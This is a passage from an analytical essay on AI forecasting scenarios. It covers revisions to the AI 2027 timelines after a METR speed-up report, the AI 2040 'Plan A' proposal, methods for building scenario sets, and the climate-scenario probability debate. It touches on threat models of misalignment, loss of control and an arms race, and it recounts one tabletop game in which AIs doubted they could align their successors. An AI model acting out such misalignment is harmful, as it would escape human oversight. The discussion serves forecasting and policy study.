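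Filtering is a crude form of Bayes' rule. It keeps the simulated futures that fit the new data and discards the rest. This works well if the model is basically right and only its inputs were uncertain. But fewer than 4% of the simulations had reached such a speed-up, so the remaining futures may fit for the wrong reasons. In the median remaining future, for example, AI already has the *research taste* (skill at deciding what to try) of a median researcher by September 2026. Researchers could test that separately. A less strict filter would weight every future by how well it fits METR's whole range, from 1.3 to 3, rather than only the central estimate.

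Simpler methods gave later dates. Extending the recent growth in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. A projection from Anthropic's figures on the share of its research that AI had automated gave late 2027. Several of these methods rely on one company's measurements or reports about itself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

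In the end, all the authors forecast that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 without a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work arriving before 2028. They also said they had published quickly and that their explanations for the model's error were highly preliminary.

### Other readings of the same data

Several people accept that progress has sped up but draw weaker conclusions. thezvi thinks the move towards earlier dates was right, but puts the probability of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson considers it much more likely than before that AI will soon fully automate AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. He argues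 that the speed-up so far rules out the strongest claims that experiments would hold research back, but that a shortage of computing power could still do so later.

Others question whether the acceleration is real. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses put the speedup between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and that including models from every developer gave 1.4 times. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

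In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a large jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. A jump can have a one-time cause, such as a company training a much bigger model, whereas a steeper slope suggests a lasting cause of faster progress. METR's data count against a jump followed by growth at the earlier rate, as dprkay accepts.

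Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is the most direct challenge to AI 2027. It uses data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that staff gave to AI in their work. Naam finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in AI's favour, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that AI 2027's published curve overestimates this length by a factor of more than 100, and that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly than the curve from June to October.

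This is good evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what AI can do in messy work, but weaker evidence about the speed of research. AI can save researchers a lot of time through many short tasks, and researchers may give it harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR had ruled out only faster growth in training compute, so the other inputs still need to be addressed, but much of METR's reasoning about AI's share is redacted.

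Later measurements may not settle the dispute quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR post of 20 November about public models. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

### Judging the choice in hindsight

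The events of 2025 gave little support to the later chapters of *AI 2027*, even where the story was accurate, because clumsy agents and fast-growing revenue fit competing forecasts just as well. The speed-up that METR reported is more informative, because it bears on the main disagreement between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, which is whether AI will soon start improving itself. If that finding holds up, it should make people think it more likely that AI will automate AI research this decade. But it provides almost no evidence about the story's other core claims, such as those about misalignment.

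Counting the speed-up as a success for the date is also odd, because AI 2027 doesn't reach this level of acceleration until about April 2027. On this measure the story was too slow, so the evidence favours faster futures in general.

The revisions show how uncertain the date was. In December 2025, Lifland's forecast had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, so he gave AC a little over a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Eleven months later, he thought that SAR, a more advanced milestone, would probably arrive by then. A well-calibrated forecaster can make such a large revision, but not often. If she starts at 12%, she should reach 50% at most 24% of the time, because the event should happen in about half the cases where she does. One such revision doesn't show that Lifland's December forecast was bad, but it does show that readers should have paid more attention to his range, which ran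 from 2027 to 2085, than to its midpoint.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency, once we know what happened, to think it was more predictable than it was. A forecaster shows a milder version when she judges her old forecasts by her latest one. In December 2025, Lifland wrote that he was glad his April median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than his model's, because 2030 now looked more accurate. By November 2026, the model's earlier date looked better. The milestone still hadn't been reached, so both judgements compared one forecast with another.

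Even if full automation arrives in 2027, the April 2025 models were flawed. The original code contained a bug, and its result depended on a growth curve that nobody had measured. Correcting the error was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, even if the error had pushed the forecast in the right direction. The rebuilt model moved the date back largely by assuming less help from AI before full automation, and METR's report suggests that this assumption was too cautious.

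A miss would be just as easy to misread. When the scenario came out, its authors already thought that the superhuman coder would probably arrive after 2027. Showing whether the year was a sensible choice would take a long record of similar forecasts, not one wrong date. The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and its authors are now urging companies and governments to slow down. If those efforts succeed and 2027 passes uneventfully, the forecast will remain untested.

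## Choosing a path for reasons other than likelihood

An author can have good reasons to write about a future she doesn't expect. The builder from the kitchen example may spend longer explaining what to do about a gas leak than about late cabinets, although he thinks a leak is much less likely. His client would be wrong to conclude that he expects a leak.

Scenario authors can have four reasons to choose a path even if it isn't the most likely one. The stakes on that path may be unusually high, or people may have unusually great influence over how it ends. An author may also use the path to test a plan against specific events, or to show a future worth aiming for. Each of these reasons depends on claims that need evidence.

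### Stakes and influence

High stakes alone don't justify much effort. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth and nobody could deflect it, the stakes would be enormous, but working on the problem would achieve nothing. The value of working on a region depends on three things:

expected good = probability of the region × how much the work raises the chance of a good outcome there × how much better the good outcome is

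The second factor is influence and the third is the stakes. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI automates AI research within two years (the fast region) and a 50% chance that this takes decades (the slow region). After multiplying influence by stakes, she thinks a month of work would do ten times as much good in the fast region as in the slow one.

| Region | Probability | Good done if the region comes about | Expected good |
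|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 10% | 10 | 1.0 |
| Fast, if its probability is really 2% | 2% | 10 | 0.2 |

If the fast region has a 10% probability, it deserves more attention than the slow one, although it is only a fifth as likely. Below 5%, the slow region deserves more, so she still has to know roughly how probable the fast region is. If she finds 10% and 2% equally believable, she should use the average of 6%, which is just high enough to put the fast region first.

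The estimate that work in the fast region does ten times as much good is at least as uncertain as the region's probability. If the work did only four times as much good, the fast region would not be the better choice even at a probability of 10%. An author who chooses a path for its stakes therefore needs evidence that the outcome would be that much worse or better. If she also argues that people can influence the outcome, she needs to name actions that would change it and show that people could take them in time.

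A higher score doesn't mean the fast region should get all the effort, because the first few people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the next few. If each doubling of effort in a region adds the same amount of good, scores of 1.0 and 0.5 imply she should divide her time two to one.

The stakes may have played a small part in the choice of 2027. One of the scenario's authors later said in an online discussion that he had probably given some weight to telling people that things could get crazy very soon, though he wasn't sure this had affected the decision. Another participant would have preferred a date between 2028 and 2030, because many people will dismiss the whole warning if 2027 passes quietly. An author considering an early date has to weigh the preparation time people could gain if it proves right against the loss of credibility if it proves wrong.

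A commenter under AI Futures Project's announcement of its 2026 scenario takes the argument from influence much further. He thinks the situation is so dire that people should put most of their energy into unlikely futures in which humanity gets lucky. He calls this "playing to our outs", as a card player does when only one card can save her and she plays as if it will come. This is sound if every other card loses, but if she has misjudged her hand, she may throw away a decent chance of winning without that card. Someone who plans only for lucky futures therefore needs strong evidence that effort would achieve little in the others.

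### Planning for many dates or for early ones

In the second half of his essay *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that people who are unsure when transformative AI will arrive should plan for the whole range of credible dates. They shouldn't pick the date they like best, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. They also can't wait for the uncertainty to clear up, because by then it will probably be too late for anything but crude measures.

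Ord wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early dates. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk prepare too little for later ones, and neglect projects that take five years or more to have an effect, such as starting a research field or writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and gives transformative AI a one in five chance of arriving within that time. The book therefore keeps about 80% of the value it would have if transformative AI were certain not to arrive first.

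The world will also be different at later dates. By 2035 the United States will have had at least two more presidential elections, other companies may lead the industry, and China may make its own advanced chips. Ord concludes that people should be less enthusiastic about plans that depend on today's politics and companies.

A commenter on the essay agreed that forecasts should be wide, but argued that most people should still work on scenarios where AI arrives soon, because they have more influence there. His reasons were that fewer people are working on the problem now than will be later, that the near future is easier to plan for because less will have changed, and that early arrival is more dangerous. He also thinks that work aimed at early dates usually remains useful if AI arrives late, and that the reverse is less true. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated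 within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

A hypothetical choice between two projects shows what the disagreement depends on. A quick project does 1 unit of good no matter when AI arrives. A long project does 2 units, but only if AI takes more than five years to arrive. However, the quick project may do more than 1 unit if AI arrives early, because people have more influence then.

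| Chance that AI arrives within five years | Good done by the quick project if AI arrives early | Expected good of the quick project | Expected good of the long project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

With Ord's 20%, the long project is the better choice unless early work has more than four times the influence. With the commenter's 50%, any extra influence for early work favours the quick project. The two men were forecasting different milestones, so their probabilities aren't exactly comparable. If METR's later finding about faster research at Anthropic holds up, early dates have become more likely and the case for quick projects is stronger than when Ord wrote in March 2026.

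The commenter's claim about influence needs more support. People don't always have more influence in a more dangerous situation, since some situations are so dangerous that little can be done. Another participant pointed out that the sooner AI arrives, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time, which makes alignment research look less attractive and efforts to gain time more attractive.

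Ord's argument also has a gap. Whether the field is neglecting long projects depends on how its people and money are divided now, and he says he isn't sure, because the full picture is hard to see. A count of who is working on what would help more than another forecast.

Both views leave room for a scenario like *AI 2027*, though neither supports planning around one year alone. Ord expects transformative AI to arrive much later, but he says that if it arrived within about two years, he would bet on something like the *AI 2027* story. Someone who thinks such an early date improbable can still use the scenario to prepare for it.

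### Testing a plan against events

A path can also be useful because it tests a plan. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 AI Futures Project post by Joshua Turner and Kokotajlo, recommends that supporters of a policy proposal try to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. At each point, they should ask what happens next and whether everyone involved is following their own interests. If they can't write such a scenario, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

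The group found such a flaw in its own work. In an early version of its next scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder. The writers then realised that each country would need a way to check that the other was complying, and that much of the necessary technology didn't exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it. The change also affected what they wanted governments to do now. Someone could argue for an international pause for years without noticing the problem, because the proposal alone doesn't include a date by which the technology has to work.

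In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo says that inspectors could already enforce a pause by visiting data centres and checking that the chips are unplugged and cold. But no one could use those chips until new monitoring devices were ready, which he thinks would take six to eighteen months. He estimates that the first devices would cost a few billion dollars.

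Turner and Kokotajlo say that a policy can pass the test and still not be good overall. They compare the test to asking construction firms for a blueprint and a cost estimate before awarding a contract, which rules out firms that can't supply them but doesn't prove that a firm that can should get the job.

A path chosen to test a policy needs only to be plausible, but the author must show that its events could happen and that the policy would have the effects she describes. She still needs to consider probability when deciding how much the test matters. For smaller policies, Turner and Kokotajlo suggest finding a scenario in which the policy makes a difference, then asking how likely that scenario is and how much the writer had to change her main forecast to reach it. If a policy helps only after five lucky coincidences, the scenario shows that the policy is weak.

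The test also has weaknesses. One reader objected that political leaders don't always follow their country's interests, so a scenario in which everyone behaves sensibly may be a poor guide. Planners may also become attached to the story they used. Brookings (2020) warns that *anchoring*, in which a first estimate pulls later ones towards it, is more likely when people plan from a single scenario. Turner and Kokotajlo call this perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario, and recommend choosing policies that would also work in many other plausible scenarios.

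### A future to aim for

The scenario the group was testing became *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China together delay superintelligence to 2040. It would have arrived in 2030 if governments had done nothing. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, recommends this course and calls it "plausible enough to aim for".

The plan bans the rapid loop in which AI automates AI research, and requires companies to publish how they train their most advanced systems. Companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability, so none gets far ahead. If the agreement breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has added since the agreement began. In the mid-2030s AI development pauses at roughly the level of the best human experts, and vast numbers of these AIs help solve alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

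Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, argues for describing success in detail because it is easier to design a strategy for reaching one particular outcome than for avoiding many. It suggests that the description should be plausible, guide people's actions, and keep reducing the danger over time. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* (2026) that it is good to recommend what would help even if the audience probably won't listen. That is a fair reason to make the recommendation, but it isn't evidence that the plan is plausible.

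On 80,000 Hours, the authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that Plan A or something like it happens. That is non-negligible but far from "more likely than not". Kokotajlo considers a major deal with China unlikely, and full research transparency probably the least likely part of the plan. Even if governments adopt the plan, he sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

Whether people should work for the plan depends on how much their work would change its chances, which these figures don't measure. Suppose a campaign would raise the probability of Plan A from 10% to 11%, and the plan would cut the risk of catastrophe from 55% to 15%. The campaign would then lower the overall risk by 0.4 percentage points. If the same people could instead make a modest safety law 10 percentage points more likely, and the law would cut the risk by 3 points, they would lower the overall risk by 0.3 points.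 Campaigning for Plan A is slightly better in this example, but it would be worse if it raised the plan's chances by only half a point.

The authors also have to show that the plan would work if governments tried it. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the scenario stipulates a wise American government, but every other country has to behave believably and tries to thwart America when that serves its interests. Most of the plot is therefore a conditional projection. Kokotajlo similarly describes everything except the main recommendations as a prediction of what would follow from them.

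Much of the plot then depends on whether China would agree and whether either side could cheat. According to Alexander, the group thinks China might accept because it is behind and an enforced tie would improve its position. The group also estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach a dangerous level. Critics can check each of these claims without first deciding how wise the next American president will be.

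Tabletop games may provide some further evidence about how a deal like Plan A would go. The group has played about ten that began with the United States and China already interested in such a deal. These went much better on average than its usual games, although a few ended in disaster. They provide almost no evidence about whether there will be a deal, because they assumed the step that Kokotajlo himself considers unlikely.

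Critics have accused the group of selective optimism. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on the plan, objects that the countries have no procedure for settling disputes, apart from arguing and making threats, before they start destroying each other's data centres. A commenter on the group's announcement noticed that the story also leaves out an obvious alternative, in which the American government takes over the AI companies. Kokotajlo accepts that there would be a lot of yelling and that the deal might collapse, but thinks the world would then be no worse off than if it had never made the deal.

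Timing may be a more serious problem. The agreement in the published story begins in 2029, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo gave an even chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. By that forecast, the agreement had about a 50% chance of starting too late, and in November the group moved its forecasts earlier still. He now wishes the story had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, partly because negotiations with China might take too long. The recommendation would still hold after that revision, but the dates in the title might need to change.

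A recommendation also has to be better than the alternatives. The scenario includes a rival called Plan S, in which governments shut down frontier AI development. In a passage quoted in *Executive summary*, the authors say that even a well-run version would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so. Kokotajlo says he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that countries could keep such a deal stable for decades. Disclosing this is useful because critics can see which evidence could change the choice.

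Readers can still find it hard to tell advice from prediction. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes Krier's objection that scenarios blend descriptions, predictions and value judgements into one big story, and that it is easy to design one that favours a particular outcome. Kokotajlo partly concedes the point about blending. For example, the American government in the story pays its citizens a dividend from AI wealth and gives foreigners less. The dividend is a recommendation, but the smaller payment to foreigners is a prediction, and he would prefer equal payments in the long run. The team published a supplement that separates the two kinds of claim, though he thinks it could have been clearer.

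### Can a story help cause a race?

*AI 2040* is meant to help bring about the future it describes. If stories can do that, *AI 2027* might do the same unintentionally. American officials who read that China will steal an American model and race to catch up may decide to move faster, and Chinese officials may reason the same way about America.

This could happen even if neither government wanted a race. Suppose each will race only if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other will, and each currently puts that chance at 35%. A widely read scenario then persuades both that it is 45%. Both start racing, and each takes the other's behaviour as proof that the scenario was right. Kokotajlo describes a similar loop when he explains how Plan A could fail. If the two countries stop being open with each other, each will fear that the other is racing, so both will probably race.

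The main reply is that a reader who accepts the whole story has less reason to race. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. On those same assumptions, they say, a race makes great-power war, loss of control over AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. *AI 2027* illustrates this danger vividly with a race ending in which everyone in both countries dies. Companies were also competing to build more powerful AI long before it came out.

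This reply works only if readers remember the dangers of superintelligence as well as its advantages. A minister who hears a two-minute summary may remember only that superintelligence wins wars and that China is close behind. Even readers who remember the dangers may not act on them. In one of the group's tabletop games, AIs at several companies warned that they probably couldn't align their successors and recommended a pause. The players who ran the companies told them to go faster so that a rival wouldn't win. One game is weak evidence, but it shows how people can accept a warning and still feel unable to act on it unless their rivals do too.

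It is unclear whether *AI 2027* has made a race more or less likely. An author can reduce the risk of a race by showing a believable way to avoid one, because officials have less reason to race if they expect the other side to accept a deal. *AI 2040* could help even if governments never follow its details.

### Counting the stakes twice

The usual mistake with all four grounds is to choose a path for its stakes and later cite it as likely. Suppose the forecaster from the first example spends a year writing about the fast region and begins to treat its 10% chance as 50%. Its score rises from 1.0 to 5.0, and she may stop working on everything else. She has counted the stakes twice, first as a reason to care about the region and then as evidence that it is likely.

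Authors can make this mistake honestly because, as Turner and Kokotajlo warn, a detailed story can come to seem more likely to its writer as well as its readers. A writer who records her probability estimate before starting the story could check her later judgment against it.

People can also make the mistake by switching claims in the middle of an argument. A defender of *AI 2027* might call it a best guess, say only that it's worth preparing for when a critic shows that 2027 is improbable, and call it a best guess again once the critic has left. Both claims may be true, but they need different evidence. *AI 2027* aims for predictive accuracy, so high stakes can't justify its date as a forecast. They can still be a good reason to prepare for that date, provided that whoever makes this argument also gives the probability.

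## Publishing several scenarios, with or without probabilities

Readers who see only one scenario can easily assume it is all the author expects. An author can correct this impression by publishing other scenarios beside it. If the builder from the kitchen example describes one version of the job that ends on 10 May and another that runs into July, his client knows that he considers both possible. She still doesn't know which is more likely, and he may have left out the version that will happen.

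### How planners build a set

Planners usually start by choosing the *drivers*, the uncertain factors that most affect the outcome, and listing a few possible *states* for each. They combine the states in every possible way and discard the combinations that don't make sense. They then pick a few of the remaining combinations that differ from one another and write a story for each. Wack's first attempt at Shell, which crossed two uncertainties to get four scenarios, was a small version of this. With more drivers, planners call the method *morphological analysis*.

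Suppose an author chooses four drivers for a set of scenarios about AI, with three states each.

| Driver | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI automates AI research | Before 2030 | In the 2030s | Later or never |
| Who leads | One company, far ahead | Several companies, close together | A government project |
| Whether AIs share their developers' goals | Reliably | Mostly | No |
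| American–Chinese relations | A deal to limit AI | Peaceful rivalry | War |

These make 81 combinations (3 × 3 × 3 × 3). The author then rules out two pairs of states. She thinks the two countries wouldn't sign a deal if one company were far ahead, and that AIs too weak to automate research couldn't do much harm even with the wrong goals. Each rule removes nine combinations, and one combination breaks both rules, so 64 remain. If she writes five scenarios, 59 of the remaining combinations have no scenario.

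Neither of her rules removes a real contradiction, though both look like tests of consistency. Countries could sign a deal despite a runaway leader, but she finds this unlikely. She is therefore judging likelihood at this step, even if the finished set contains no probabilities.

The missing stories matter more if they are more probable. If we ignore the two rules and assume that the drivers are independent, each with one state that has a 60% chance and two that have 20% each, the most likely combination has a chance of about 13%. If the author writes about it and four others that each differ from it in one driver, the real outcome has about a 30% chance of being among her five. But those five stories would be much alike. If she instead picks four that differ from the first, and from one another, in at least two drivers, the chance falls to about 19%.

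A planner may still prefer the more varied set, because she learns little from five similar stories. But she shouldn't assume that the future will probably match a scenario in that set.

A scenario covers more if the author uses it to represent a group of combinations, such as all those in which AI automates research before 2030 and several companies are close together. But that group contains nine combinations, and one story can't prepare readers for all of them, because some include a deal and others a war.

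### Five scenarios with ten endings

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios for policymakers. They differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI progress fast or gradual, and in whether one actor or several control advanced AI. Each scenario has a list of baseline assumptions and two alternative endings.

The Plateau scenario, for example, assumes that companies run out of good training data, AI agents struggle with long tasks, businesses adopt AI slowly and investors lose interest. In early 2027, a fictional company bets on one last training run, with five times as much computing power as any public model had used. In one ending, the run brings only modest gains and AI stocks crash, but people later benefit from cheap, useful AI. In the other, the run succeeds, but a rival soon publishes a comparable model that anyone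 can download, a research group strips out its safeguards, and a wave of automated hacking follows.

The list of assumptions helps readers more than a footnote about uncertainty would. Someone who expects investment to keep growing can reject Plateau and say why. But the list doesn't give the probability that the assumptions hold, or the probability that the last training run succeeds if they do.

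The Centre for Future Generations says it chose the scenarios by starting with 25 factors that could change important decisions about AI and keeping nine that it judged largely independent of one another. It dropped factors that work mainly through others, such as a public backlash or a Chinese move against Taiwan, and factors that mainly follow from others, such as job losses. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers.

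The team discarded combinations that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and explains four of these exclusions:

- It left out an American–Chinese arms race without automated research, because it doubted that AI would then become a national security priority.
- It left out failed alignment without automated research, because weaker AIs would make the failure less important.
- It left out one developer leading everyone by a year while America's lead over China is under a year, unless there is an international agreement. (Read literally, a Chinese company a year ahead of everyone would meet both conditions.)
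- It left out powerful downloadable models that nobody misuses on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers.

These four exclusions cut the 512 combinations to 210. The team then reduced those to about ten storylines, mostly by grouping similar combinations, and used its own view of which futures policymakers most needed to see. It wanted no more than ten so as not to overwhelm readers. The Centre acknowledges that the method is systematic at the start and much less so at the end.

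A group of 20 experts, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, then commented on the drafts. In the first version, the arms race always led to open conflict. Some of the experts suggested that the two countries might instead settle into a long standoff, so the published scenario has one ending with open conflict and another with a standoff. Reviewers can point out a missing outcome without agreeing on how likely it is.

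The team considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it rather than which was most likely. The set still conveys some judgements about likelihood. One of its key takeaways is that futures in which AI causes no major disruption are unlikely. Three of the five scenarios also begin with fast progress, so a policymaker who treats all five as equally likely gives fast progress a 60% chance, a figure the team never claimed.

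The set may also be narrower than it looks. To compare the scenarios, the team estimated how AIs would score in each one on RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks that Lifland and Jurkovic used in their timelines forecast. In Take-off, the scenario in which AI goes on to become superintelligent, the estimated score for the end of 2025 was 1.21, the same as the median forecast on the website Metaculus. On this measure, forecasters saw about an even chance of faster progress than in the set's most dramatic scenario.

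### Letting a computer search for paths

A computer can search many more combinations than a team can discuss. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that writes one short scenario for every outcome it can reach within a fixed number of events.

The analyst first describes the situation on a certain date, what each actor wants, and which events are possible. Every event has conditions that must hold before it can happen, and effects that change the situation. The analyst also names the drivers. The program then looks for chains of events that pass four tests:

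- **Plausible:** each action must help the actor, respond to someone, or prepare for a later step that does, and the events must connect into one story.
- **Consistent:** the story must never contain two facts that the analyst has declared incompatible.
- **Relevant:** something the organisation cares about must end up different from how it started.
- **Challenging:** the story must not end in the outcome the organisation already expects.

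Finally, the program keeps one story for each combination of driver values, so two routes to the same outcome count as one scenario.

In a simplified version of Shell's situation in 1972, for example, the drivers are whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out in the Middle East, which gives four outcomes. With a limit of three events per scenario, the program finds two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, an oil-importing country resupplies its ally, and the united cartel responds with an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the importer's economy grows. A split cartel in a region at war takes four events, which exceeds the limit. The program deliberately excludes the fourth outcome, a united cartel at peace, because Shell already expected it. A set built this way is therefore not a list of everything that could happen.

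Abdelwahed and colleagues tested the program on two topics, starting from 1 January 2021 and comparing the results with events up to 1 January 2026. The first was war between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. These six countries form 15 pairs, so 32,768 combinations of wars are possible. The program took its starting situation mainly from a week of news reports, chose from 65 types of event, and could use up to five events in each story. It found eight outcomes, which involved five different wars.

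| War in at least one scenario | Did it happen by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | Yes, from February 2022 |
| Iran–Israel | Yes, in 2024 and 2025 |
| Iran–United States | Yes, in June 2025 |
| Iran–Ukraine | No |
| Russia–United States | No |

None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario actually went to war, so the other five pairs included all three real wars. Five pairs picked at random would do so only about 2% of the time. A much simpler method, picking the seven pairs that the program had already rated as hostile or tense from the news reports, does nearly as well, since those also include all three wars. The test also looks back at known events, and its designers chose which six countries to include. They don't present it as a standalone test of the program.

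The set also lacks the combination of wars that leaders actually faced. For a few days in June 2025, all three wars were under way at once. Each war is in the set, but no scenario contains all three, even with a limit of seven events, which increases the number of outcomes from eight to 11.

The stories are even less reliable. In the scenario that ends in a Russian attack, Ukraine first asks Iran for support against Russia, although the program rates Iran as hostile to Ukraine. The program returns the first valid story it finds for each outcome. Its driver values are closer to core claims than the events leading to them, which are details.

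The second topic was disruption to shipping through the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal, the port of Baltimore and the Strait of Hormuz. The drivers were whether the route closed, whether ships took another route, and whether a manufacturer that relied on the route had to stop production. The program found three outcomes for each route, or 12 in all. One matched the week in March 2021 when a container ship blocked the Suez Canal, but the researchers had used that event to set the program's thresholds, so they didn't count it. Three of the other 11 outcomes happened.

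The program correctly included ships avoiding the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023. In its story, an accident blocks the canal and the authorities clear it, but ships actually stayed away because of attacks in the Red Sea. The program also missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo and other companies halted European plants for lack of parts. In the model, a factory stops only after several late deliveries have used up its stock, which takes more than five events.

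Limiting the number of events in a scenario can hide a likely scenario from readers while showing them a less likely one. Seven late deliveries in a row may be much more likely than one war, but a low limit excludes the deliveries and allows the war. A higher limit helps but takes more computing time and memory.

The program also can't include an event that nobody has specified. When drought slowed traffic through the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across Panama by train. The model had no trains, so its ships sailed around South America. A set of AI scenarios would have the same weakness, probably to a greater degree, because the analyst would have to list in advance what systems smarter than people might do.

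Abdelwahed and colleagues treat all scenarios in a set as equally plausible, meaning that each can happen and makes sense, but readers could easily take this to mean equally likely. In an earlier IBM program, analysts estimate how likely each development is, and the program looks for the most likely chains and groups them into scenarios. Abdelwahed and colleagues' program avoids favouring familiar futures, but it does not help users decide which of the eight outcomes to prepare for first.

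### The climate scenarios

Climate scientists have been arguing for a quarter of a century about scenarios published without probabilities. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Six modelling teams developed them from four storylines, and the panel called all 40 "equally valid with no assigned probabilities of occurrence". In the same report, the panel argued that some uncertainty comes from things researchers leave out because they don't know about them, and that nobody can quantify this uncertainty even in principle.

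In May 2001 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) that people who want to combat global warming must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the 40 scenarios.

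IPCC (2007) later summarised both positions. Schneider's side thought that if experts didn't assign probabilities, decision-makers would do it themselves, without experts' techniques for controlling bias. The other side thought people understood the relevant systems so poorly that any probabilities would misrepresent how deep the uncertainty was.

Probabilities for emissions are also difficult to give because emissions depend partly on what governments do after reading the scenarios. The same is true of AI. But this is a reason to give conditional probabilities, such as the chance of each outcome if governments pass no new laws, rather than to leave probabilities out.

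Schneider's side was right that readers would assign their own probabilities. In July 2001, the month of Grubler and Nakicenovic's reply, researchers who wanted a probability range for future warming treated 35 of the scenarios as equally likely. They needed some weights, and the report deliberately identified no scenario as the most likely. But equal weights are a strong assumption, because they make a story more likely whenever modellers write more versions of it. If modellers write 12 versions of a story about coal and three of one about solar power, equal weights make the coal story four times as likely as the solar one.

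Readers of a later set of scenarios made the opposite mistake and picked one. In about 2011 climate researchers introduced four new scenarios, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, was named after the 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre that it reaches in 2100. It was near the top of the range that researchers had published for a world without climate policy. But because it was the only one of the four that assumed no such policy, many studies and news reports called it "business as usual", as if it were what would happen unless governments acted.

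Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters criticised this habit in *Nature* in January 2020. They noted that RCP8.5 required coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, and that existing policies were likely to lead to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They accepted that RCP8.5 could be useful for exploring extreme risks, but objected to treating it as the expected outcome. They also wanted scenario developers to say how likely their scenarios were.

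Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 later that year in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They calculated that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the pathway, and that RCP8.5 was also the best match through mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that this match depended on high assumed emissions from land-use change, while fossil fuel emissions were falling below the pathway.

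The two sides were partly defending different claims. A pathway can be useful for studying the risks of the next 30 years and still be a poor guide to 2100. The close match up to 2020 is also weak evidence for the rest of the pathway, because the four pathways had barely separated by then. The early chapters of *AI 2027* similarly fit several competing forecasts.

The scenarios for the next round of climate models settle part of the dispute. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who led their design, think cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent trends have made emissions as high as those in the successor to RCP8.5 implausible, and their new high scenario has lower emissions. Dropping a scenario as implausible is also a judgement of likelihood, even without a stated probability.

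It's hard to know whether probabilities would have prevented the misuse of RCP8.5. The newspapers that reported on AI 2027 knew that 2027 was only the "most likely" year and still misread it. But it would have been much harder to call RCP8.5 "business as usual" if it had carried a label such as "about a 5% chance".

### Separating the story from the estimate

Authors who attach probabilities to their scenarios have to decide who should estimate them. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that different people write the scenarios and estimate the risks. One organisation writes a detailed story about an AI catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters judges how likely the catastrophe is and how much damage it would do. The organisation combines the underwriters' estimates with what it knows about real events, publishes the result, and writes the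 next story.

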